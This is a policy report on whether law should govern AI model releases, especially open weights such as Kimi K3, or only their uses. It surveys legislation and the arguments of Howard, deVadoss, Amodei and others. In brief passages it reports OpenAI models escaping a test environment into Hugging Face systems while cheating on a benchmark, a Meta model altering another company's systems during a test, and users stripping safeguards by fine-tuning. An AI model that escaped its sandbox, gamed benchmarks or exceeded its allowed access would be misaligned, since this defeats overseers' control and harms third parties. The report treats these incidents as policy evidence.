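# Regulating knowledge and regulating use when AI model weights are both

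## What the distinction is and why model weights strain it

When a company posts a trained AI model online, it posts a very large file of numbers called model weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run, study or change the model. Lawmakers and courts have long treated publishing research separately from using it. Researchers may publish most of what they find, and the rules mainly restrict what readers then do with it. Model weights fit this distinction poorly because publishing them also gives people a working tool.

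On 27 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, posted the weights of its model Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing models. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* (2026), the company also released a technical report and some of its software for running AI agents at scale. The report is an ordinary scientific publication, and a reader has to learn from it before doing anything with it, whereas the weights can be used without such study. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The model's information page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, offers the weights for "research, deployment, and further innovation", which includes both study and use.

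### Three meanings of the division

Traditionally, the default has been to let people publish knowledge and to punish harmful uses of it. For example, a chemist may publish a paper on how a poisonous compound forms and what it does to the body. A reader who makes the compound and puts it in someone's food commits a crime, but ordinarily neither the chemist nor the journal is guilty of it. The freedom to publish was never complete. Governments classify some military research, and reviewers look at some dual-use biology (research done for good ends whose results could also cause serious harm) before it is published.

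People who appeal to this division in arguments about AI can mean any of three things.

They may mean research versus application, which are two kinds of activity. A laboratory that makes a few milligrams of the poison to test an antidote is doing research, and a factory that sells it as rat bait is applying the result, whether or not either publishes anything. In AI, training and testing a model are research, and deploying it for customers is application.

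People who distinguish knowledge from use may mean the difference between publication and conduct, or between telling people something and doing it. Free speech protections apply here, which is why people keep bringing up the American lawsuits of the 1990s over encryption code in disputes about weights.

Or they may mean model versus use, which separates a thing from what people do with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call the choice between regulating AI models and regulating their uses the key debate in policy for the most advanced systems. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, the International Center for Law & Economics' survey of bills in American states, uses "model" only for the core software, meaning the weights, and "system" for the wider product with its interface, data connections and guardrails. The survey found that state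 bills often use the two words loosely, and that most of them do not regulate how developers build AI.

In practice, a rule or a release can involve one of these meanings or several. A company that trains a model and runs it only on its own servers has published nothing, so a rule requiring it to test the model raises the question of whether to regulate the model or its use, and has little to do with publication. When Moonshot posted K3, it published a model, and its stated purpose covered both research and application. A person can consistently defend a chemist's right to print a paper and favour compulsory tests for AI models, because the two positions concern different distinctions.

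### What model weights are

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule that the government abandoned two days before companies had to comply, explains weights in plain terms. Engineers first design an architecture, a series of mathematical operations arranged in a particular way, and write it in code. At that stage the program's outputs are largely meaningless. The engineers then train the model by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm checks the quality of the outputs and adjusts the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. Those numbers are the weights, and together with the architecture they make a working copy of the model.

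To answer a prompt, a computer converts the text into numbers and passes them through the model's layers (K3 has 93), combining them with the weights at each layer. This produces a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. The computer picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is finished.

Weights resemble papers, source code and compiled programs without fully matching any of them. A paper describes a method, which the reader has to understand and carry out. Source code also explains a method to people who can read it, but it can be translated into a form that runs on a machine. A compiled program is that translated form, which runs directly but is very hard for people to read. In practice, weights come closest to a compiled program, since nobody can read them as an explanation and they work as soon as suitable software loads them.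 But nobody wrote them, and they have no human-readable original. Weights are also far more general. A compiled payroll program does payroll, whereas K3 writes software, interprets images or drafts a legal memo depending on what the user types.

Anyone who holds the weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new data. This costs a tiny fraction of the original training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that users can remove a model's built-in safeguards this way at minimal cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident.

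Weights carry knowledge, and researchers who have them can probe how a model works in ways that outsiders to a closed model cannot, but they usually cannot recreate the model from scratch. Most releases described as "open source" provide less than the term implies. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the recipe for the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This report therefore uses the narrower term "open-weight model" for a model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A typical open-weight release provides the finished tool more completely than the knowledge of how to build one, whereas a chemistry paper explains how to make a substance without supplying it.

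A model's capability does not come entirely from the file, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that what an advanced system can do depends increasingly on the software around the model and on how much computing power the operator uses for each answer. Two people who download the same file may get different results from it.

### How large the file is and what it takes to run it

The arithmetic is simple. Developers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which for present purposes means its number of weights. A common format stores each weight in two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up

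70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes.

The 140-gigabyte file would fit on an inexpensive portable drive. Running the model is harder, because the computer needs the weights in fast memory. Two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold them, with 20 gigabytes left over for the conversation in progress. Rounding every weight to four bits (half a byte) shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes but somewhat reduces the model's quality. A well-equipped laptop or a single workstation card can then run it.

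K3 is forty times larger. Its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes at four bits. Moonshot trained the model to work in a four-bit format. Willison gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than 1.4 because the format also stores some scaling numbers. K3 is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only part of the network, about 104 billion weights, for each fragment of text. This reduces computation but saves very little memory, because the next fragment may need a different part. A version of the model page for Dell hardware lists only one compatible machine, a data-centre server built around Nvidia's B300 processors. Few individuals own such a server, but many companies do, and anyone can rent one.

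### The range of release

Developers can offer a model without making its weights public. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send prompts and receive answers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. With a gated download, users apply for access, and those the provider approves receive the weights file. With open weights, anyone can download the file.

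| Form of release | Who holds the weights | What the provider can see and stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The provider | Sees prompts and answers; can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model |
| Gated download | The provider and approved users | Knows who received a copy; relies on contracts to control what they do with it |
| Open weights | Anyone | Cannot watch use on other people's machines or recall copies |

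Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024), submitted to the US government, separates two questions within this range: how widely a model is available, and whether users get the weights. A chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users without any of them holding the weights, while a gated model may have a few hundred users who all hold them. Some writers want more use of the middle of the range. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might one day give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users.

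The same model can also move along the range. Moonshot first offered K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its own apps and API, then posted the weights in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Companies outside China also release weights openly. The French company Mistral posted the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

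Open-weight models can also be hosted. The companies that sell access to K3 run their own copies, so their customers can use the model without having the file themselves. Moonshot's licence requires a hosting company whose group earns more than $20 million over twelve months to get a separate agreement before using K3 commercially.

Hosted access gives the provider real but incomplete control. The NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, noted in a 2024 report on open weights that users of closed models can also get around safeguards by wording prompts cleverly or, where the provider allows it, by fine-tuning through an API. But it judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

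### Three conditions behind the older division

No statute lists the conditions that the division between publishing and use depends on. The three described below come from this report's own analysis. They were usually true of published research, and they made it reasonable to leave publication alone and punish misuse.

One condition is that published work informs people and does not act by itself. A paper on poisons has no effect until a reader acts on it. A file of weights on a disk is just as inert, but once somebody starts the model, much of the work that follows can go on without a person. In an agent, a surrounding program runs the model's output as a command on a computer, feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next step. Moonshot advertises K3 as handling long programming sessions "with minimal human oversight". That is a seller's description, but it is consistent with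 Mozilla's figures, which put the best closed models at tasks of eight to twelve hours and open models about four months behind. Ordinary software also met this condition poorly, since a computer virus acts without its author, but weights widen the range of things a single published file can do.

It also mattered that acting on knowledge took further skill or materials. Someone who has read about a poison still needs training, equipment and ingredients to make it, and may fail, lose interest or attract attention at each stage. AI models can supply some of the skill. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that they increasingly help laypeople write code or use scientific tools that once required specialists. The effect varies greatly with the kind of harm. The code a model writes may be most of what an attack on a computer network requires, but a poisoner with an excellent model still has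 to obtain the chemicals and handle them safely.

Finally, the authorities had to find and reach whoever took that step. Someone who makes a poison buys supplies, works in a particular place and lives under some country's law. In the NTIA's words, developers who release weights "give up control over and visibility into" what users do, and they cannot take the weights back. Licence terms help only where somebody can enforce them. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

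This last condition probably holds better for the largest models than for small ones. A 70-billion-weight model can run unseen on a laptop, while a model of K3's size needs expensive servers, whose owners are mostly companies with addresses, customers and tax records. This advantage lasts only as long as strong capabilities require large models. The condition also holds better for hosted models, since the provider can see what a user asks for and close the account. But a hosted model can still act on its own once a user starts it, and can supply skill the user lacks, even if its weights are unpublished.

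### Three views of what the law should do

Supporters of use-based regulation hold that the law should punish harmful acts rather than regulate models. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the comparison with hammers, since the law punishes an attack with a hammer but has no special regime for making hammers. Others treat the release of a dangerous model as supplying a capability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release because nobody can withdraw released weights, though he opposes a ban on open weights. A third group would direct the law at developers and at degrees of access. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose duties for the few large companies at the frontier, whatever models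 they build, and Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety.

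## The view that law should govern use and leave models alone

Supporters of use-based regulation want the law to treat AI models as it already treats published research. Developers would remain free to build and publish models, and legal duties would fall on the people and companies that use them. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-created the fastai software library, made an early version of the case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Matt Perault made a similar argument to American lawmakers in January 2025 for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In February 2026 the technologist John deVadoss added a graded scheme of duties in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

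### How the argument runs

Howard describes a model as a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers. It affects nobody until someone connects it to a system that can act, such as the software a hospital uses to choose treatments. Howard therefore concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity" and that the law should regulate that connection instead. Perault adds that most harmful uses are already illegal. A person who commits fraud with AI is guilty of fraud, and rules about the mathematics of training would not change that. Perault would rather give prosecutors technical training and help government agencies share information.

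Events in 2026 count against Howard's inference as it stands. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) recounts that in July, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the companies had not yet released the models involved in that summer's incidents. A defender of Howard can reply that running a model in a test is already a use of it. That seems right, but then a law on use has to cover tests inside developers' laboratories, contrary to what Howard's slogan "Regulate usage, not development" suggests.

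The case also depends on how easily people can copy weights. Howard argued that anyone shut out of the best models could steal them, bribe an employee or train a rival for about $100 million, which every company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest could afford. DeVadoss argues that nobody can recall weights once they are out. On this view, restrictions on publishing would burden companies that obey the law with paperwork, while reckless developers would move abroad or underground.

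But rules on use also bind only people who obey them. A swindler will ignore a duty to disclose AI, just as a thief ignores a licence. The important difference is how easily the authorities can find developers and users, and in 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies building the most advanced systems at five to ten. However, American rules are hard to enforce against Moonshot in Beijing. The copying argument is therefore most convincing when an equally good foreign model is already available, and weaker for a model that is well ahead of anything people can download.

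Supporters also argue that the maker of a general tool cannot foresee everything people will do with it. Howard (2024) made this argument in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, which opposed a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to plan for, and take reasonable care against, mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Howard compared a model to a web browser or a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If makers were liable anyway, Howard wrote, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to produce such tools.

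An essay in Fortune (2026) raises the same problem with testing before release, because no tester can predict what a system will do with a tool that does not exist yet. Dhar and Sedoc (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, from building DBOT, a system in which several AI agents work together to value companies' shares. They think it is practically impossible for the technology to provide hard guarantees, and they want legislation and company monitoring to focus on use.

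Makers can still have duties under a law that governs use. A carmaker cannot foresee every journey, but the law still requires working brakes. Howard accepts that toolmakers may be liable if they were negligent or "clearly and directly contributed" to the harm. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which precautions a developer can reasonably take. Open weights make that question harder to answer because users can remove the developer's safeguards.

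The last part of the argument is about what society would lose if models were restricted. Howard argues that the only way to ensure nobody misuses a general-purpose model is to deny everyone direct access to it and offer a limited service instead. The companies running the service would still have the full version, and if AI became powerful enough, they could become more powerful than governments. Perault worries that startups, which a16z calls "Little Tech", cannot pay dozens of lawyers to work through rules that large companies can afford to follow. Perault also points out that Congress encouraged the early internet without regulating the protocols that carry web pages and email, and that people who broke the law online were still liable.

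Researchers also have a stake in open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Open models have also helped defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the July attack, security restrictions on commercial closed models blocked the work, so it ran open models on its own machines. This is only one incident, and a closed provider could fix the problem by giving trusted defenders wider access, but Hugging Face did not have that access the week it needed help.

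### The July 2026 letter

Twenty-five companies and organisations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) on 24 July 2026. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reported growing speculation at the time that the Trump administration might restrict open models, partly because Chinese ones had become so popular.

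The signatories ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and want narrow legal remedies against anyone who unlawfully extracts value from a closed model. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. They answer that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

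The letter is narrower than the proposals from Howard or deVadoss. Its signatories oppose a ban and favour protections tied to demonstrated harms, but they do not describe a system of rules on use or say whether a developer should have to test a model before posting it.

This may help explain how such different companies could sign. The first 25 included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the following weekend. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic was not among them, although it also opposes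 a ban.

Many of the signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so each additional model can bring it customers. 吕 (2026) reported in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, and that Microsoft, though OpenAI's largest shareholder, also earns money by renting out computing power for open models. Venture capital firms back startups that cannot afford to train a large model. According to Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, one of the first 25 signatories was a lobbying group whose founding was led by Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, and both firms also signed separately. The sceptics have financial interests too. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue from models that only they can supply, and both were preparing to sell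 shares to the public.

The Huxiu commentary also questions the letter's comparison with open-source software, since programmers can check source code line by line for flaws but cannot do the same with weights. The comparison partly holds, because open weights let many more people test a model, but those people can find less by reading weights than by reading source code.

### One model under three sets of duties

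DeVadoss explains in more detail than Perault what rules on use might contain. The duties would increase with the stakes, so the same model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, could face light rules for one use and heavy ones for another.

Chatting with K3 about homework is in the lowest tier. The chat provider would have to disclose that users are talking to an AI, publish rules on acceptable use and give people a way to report bad answers. Using the same weights to sort job applications would be in a middle tier, because the results affect people's livelihoods. The employer would need a written risk assessment, meaningful human oversight, and a record of where the model came from and how it performed in tests. An electricity company that lets K3 help run a power grid would face stricter duties. It would have to test the system for that job before connecting it, monitor it afterwards and report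 incidents, and in some cases it would need official permission. DeVadoss would confine functions that are hazardous in themselves, such as faking a person's voice to defeat an identity check, to verified operators in licensed facilities.

The scheme has an advantage over a single test of the model. Unlike Moonshot, the electricity company knows which equipment K3 can switch off and what would happen if it did. No general test in Beijing could show how the model behaves with the electricity company's control software.

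The employer is in a harder position because it has to document a model whose developer, like those in Mozilla's survey, may have disclosed little about the training data. The employer can test the model on its own job applications, but it cannot document how the model was trained if the developer never published that information. A law on use may therefore need to place some duties on developers, if only to inform their customers.

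The tiers are also easy to cross. A manager can turn a casual conversation with a model into a hiring decision by pasting in fifty job applications and asking for a ranking. The provider of a hosted model might notice, but if the manager runs a private copy, nobody else will see it happen.

### Whether rules on use burden more people

Businesses often complain that rules on models are burdensome. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in 2024 that this complaint applies better to rules on use, which often cover far more people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, because a regulator of use must monitor what everyone does with AI, whereas a developer can handle a rule about the technology on its own. Dean Ball, one of the two writers who favour regulating developers, quotes both in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*.

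Texas soon provided a test case when state representative Giovanni Capriglione filed House Bill 1709 in December 2024. The bill's opening words describe it as a measure on "the use of artificial intelligence systems" by businesses and state agencies. It covered high-risk systems, meaning those that influence important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing or healthcare. According to the National Law Review, companies using such systems would have had to assign people to oversee the decisions, and to notify the authorities within ten days of learning that a system had discriminated against someone or was likely to.

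Fortune (2025) reported that each company would have needed to write an impact assessment every year (twice a year, according to the National Law Review) and another within 90 days of any "intentional and substantial modification". Ball observed that developers modify the leading language models almost monthly, so their customers would have been writing assessments constantly.

Suppose 1,000 employers use one model to screen applicants. A rule requiring the model to be tested would put the work on one developer. Under HB 1709, all 1,000 employers would have had to assess their systems, and again after each major update. They might share templates or hire the same consultant, but each would be responsible for its own assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that this would also hurt developers indirectly, because the cost would lead customers to buy less AI.

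Ball replies to Hammond by separating rules on the use of a technology from rules on conduct. The EU's AI Act prohibits the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A human manager may lawfully look at an employee's face and guess that the employee is upset. When OpenAI demonstrated in 2024 that GPT-4o could make the same guess through a phone camera, the European rule raised the odd possibility that ordinary users might break the law by asking it to. A law on conduct would apply if the manager mistreated the employee, whether or not the manager had used AI. Ball would mostly rely on existing laws of this kind and amend them where AI makes new crimes possible.

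This reply works well for Perault, who also wants the authorities to enforce existing laws. It works less well for deVadoss, whose middle tier would require employers to write risk assessments and oversee results, much as Texas's HB 1709 would have. DeVadoss could answer that most everyday uses would face only light duties, but HB 1709 also targeted high-risk systems, and its critics still found it excessive.

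Texas eventually moved towards regulating conduct. HB 1709 stalled, and in June 2025 Governor Greg Abbott signed a different bill, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*, the new law prohibits people from intentionally developing or deploying AI to discriminate, impair constitutional rights or incite crime. The state attorney general can also ask companies for high-level information about their systems. These requirements are much lighter than those in HB 1709, but they don't cover unintentional discrimination. If an employer carelessly bought a biased screening tool, a rejected applicant would have to rely on older discrimination law.

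Hammond accepted that laws on conduct are better than European-style rules on use, but replied that conduct laws still apply to everyone and do not settle whether the government should pay special attention to the few laboratories that train the largest models. A state can punish fraud and also require those laboratories to test what they build. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, takes a similar position from the other side of the debate, considering it as important to manage risk in the industries that apply AI as in the most advanced models.

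### Users whom the law cannot reach

An employer or an electricity company has an address, a reputation and money to lose, but someone who runs downloaded weights under a false name in another country may have none of these that the law can reach.

Suppose a fraud brings in $10,000 and the fine is $100,000. A swindler who cares only about money will be deterred if the chance of paying the fine is above 10 percent. If that chance falls to 1 percent, the fine has to exceed $1 million to deter the swindler, and few swindlers could pay that. Even the harshest penalty may not deter someone who wants to kill many people, and punishment afterwards would not undo the deaths.

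A speaker in a Canadian parliamentary record on openparliament.ca concludes that some extreme risks "irreducibly, come from the model". The speaker argues that nobody can count all the uses of a general-purpose system, so regulating them one by one can't keep up.

One answer from supporters of use-based regulation is that restricting publication would not stop such people either, since they could steal weights or download a foreign model. This is a good answer once an equivalent model is available, but until then a restriction might at least delay them.

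Howard would also protect what an attacker needs besides the model. Laboratories could control access to dangerous chemicals, and manufacturers could secure the desktop machines that print DNA. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need a safety check first. Howard admits that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, but considers it much smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. The approach suits biological and chemical attacks better than attacks on computer networks, which require few physical materials.

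DeVadoss would rely on the businesses between a model and its victims, including cloud providers, app stores, payment companies and insurers. They could check who their customers are and refuse to serve dangerous applications. A cloud provider can do this for a model as large as K3, but not for one that runs on a laptop.

The signatories of the July letter put more trust in defenders, who can use open models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* that Amodei disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Which side benefits more probably depends on the field. A model that finds a flaw in a program can often help write the fix, and a well-run company can install that fix within hours. A model that helps design a pathogen might also help design a vaccine,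 but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients.

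## The view that releasing a dangerous model is supplying a capability

Supporters of release control want governments to be able to restrict or license the release of a dangerous model's weights. They compare the developer to a supplier of dangerous products. A pharmacist who sells opioids without prescriptions breaks the law even if every buyer takes them safely, and a dealer in explosives needs a licence before the first sale. In both cases the law applies before anyone misuses the product, because a few buyers could do great harm and the police might not catch them in time.

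Hammers, which a16z uses as a comparison, need no such rules because one attacker with a hammer can hurt only a few people. Whether a model is more like a hammer or a box of explosives depends on what it can do, so most supporters propose testing the most capable models before release and leaving the rest alone.

### What a developer gives up by posting the weights

The main argument is that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Suppose reviewers miss a dangerous ability, and users discover it a month after the model comes out. If the model is hosted, the provider can block the relevant requests or withdraw the model, so the public is exposed for about a month. If the weights are public, the same mistake leaves the public exposed until people find some other protection, which might take two years.

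Holding a model back is easier to reverse than releasing it. A developer who waits six months and finds nothing wrong can still post the weights. Researchers and businesses go without the model in the meantime, so the argument for waiting is strongest where the possible harm is very large and people cannot already download an equally capable model.

Companies sometimes report serious problems after a model is public. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, recounts that Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to the public through an API on 9 July 2026. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that the model had altered another company's internal systems during a security test. Muse Spark 1.1 is hosted, so Meta could still restrict or retrain it.

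A second argument is that a released model lacks some of the safeguards a hosted model usually has. The provider of a hosted model trains it to refuse some requests, runs separate filters on prompts and answers, and watches for suspicious accounts. Only the trained refusals remain when the weights are released, and MacCarthy notes that users can sometimes remove those within minutes. Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. The demonstration shows that the refusals were gone, but not that the answer would have worked or that it went beyond what a textbook contains.

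Some critics conclude that testing open models is pointless, since attackers will use a modified version. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is only partly convincing, because a provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data and close the account. A better answer is to test open models as attackers will use them, by first training away the refusals and then measuring how much the model helps with, say, an attack on a computer network. If it helps very little, the missing safeguards hardly matter. Under this approach, the same weights might pass as a hosted service but fail as a download, because the download is tested without safeguards.

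### How far its supporters would go

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026), Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The essay compares advanced models to aircraft, which need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks, and with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their weights, since the theft of a hosted model can do as much damage as its release.

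Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that the company's proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. That same month, the government's order to Anthropic over its Mythos model showed how little settled procedure existed. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* discusses the order.

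Amodei's July statement applied the argument to open weights. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open models. Amodei replied that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said tests should determine whether a particular open model is riskier than a closed one. He would exempt less capable models made by startups and universities. He conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part.

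Critics doubt Anthropic's motives. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds the security concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

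The commercial objection has some merit even if the same tests apply to everyone. Anthropic's own models would have to pass, at the company's expense. But open models will fail more often than hosted ones if safeguards are removed before danger is measured, so the rule could still leave Anthropic with fewer competitors. That is a reason to have someone other than the companies design the tests, but it does not show that the dangers are imaginary.

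In October other critics attacked Anthropic for asking too little in a draft bill that it was showing to members of Congress and that Politico had obtained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill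 after a safety backlash* (2026).

A requirement that harm be "imminent" is particularly hard to apply to open weights. If a hosted model becomes dangerous, officials can wait until the danger is close and then order the provider to switch it off. With open weights, an attack may come a year after release, when an order to the developer would achieve nothing. Officials would have to act before release, while the harm was still distant and its imminence hardest to prove.

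Other supporters go further than Anthropic. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders in September to ask for binding government standards, and for independent evaluation before companies deploy models internally or externally. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). MacCarthy wants to ban any model, open or closed, that fails its assessment. OpenAI, which signed the July letter defending open weights, once openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

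### SB 1047 and the problem with counting computation

California came close to adopting a form of release control in 2024 with SB 1047, the bill that Howard opposed. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Before release, they would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. They would also have needed the ability to shut down any copies they controlled. If someone cheaply fine-tuned a covered model, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that the altered version was safe. That would have been difficult for a company that posted its weights, because it could not know how others would change them.

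The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, mainly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and because the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

A threshold based on training computation is appealing because developers can estimate the computation before training begins, and regulators can check it against records. Such a threshold also exempts nearly all startups and universities. But training computation is only loosely related to what a model can do.

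Kimi K3 illustrates the difficulty. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as

6 × weights in use × fragments of training text.

Because K3 has 104 billion weights in use, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion fragments to reach 10²⁶ operations. Training it on 40 trillion would take about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold. This estimate leaves out later training by trial and error, which can add a great deal, so K3 may have used more. Even so, a threshold of 10²⁶ could well miss K3, the model that set off the July dispute.

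Better training methods widen the gap. If developers become three times as efficient in a year, they can get the same ability from a third of the computation, so a model above the computing threshold one year can have an equal below it the next. Distillation has a similar effect, because the new model acquires abilities that another company paid to develop. Amodei's July statement describes distillation as much more efficient than training from scratch, which is a good argument against the threshold in the June essay.

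The $100 million condition was also flawed because falling computing prices could exempt equally capable models. Suppose a rented processor performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 71 million processor-hours and costs $143 million. If the rental price falls to $1, the same run costs $71 million, and SB 1047 would not have covered the resulting model.

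A threshold is easier to defend as a way of choosing which models to test than as a measure of danger. Even then, a regulator needs to be able to lower it, or to include a model that falls below it but does unusually well on tests of dangerous abilities.

After the veto, state legislators moved away from blocking releases. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the next bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency and less on liability. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting that California, New York and Illinois had enacted by October 2026.

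### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have since returned to the idea of blocking dangerous models. According to Biometric Update, a 2025 bill would have prohibited developers from deploying a model, including by open-source release, unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme.

By early December 2026 there were three main proposals, none of them law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how early the government can step in.

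| Proposal | Training | Testing | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No direct limit on the pace of development | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | No direct limit on the pace of development | Independent organisations | Developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government can limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or external deployment | Model must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary can block it |

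The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan later revised, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Posting weights fits this definition because people who download them can copy and modify the model.

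The text also covers a company that hosts a model first and posts the weights later. It lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can count as a substantial modification, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. According to the official summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), developers must publish information before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. An assessment of the hosted version would therefore not automatically cover the downloadable weights.

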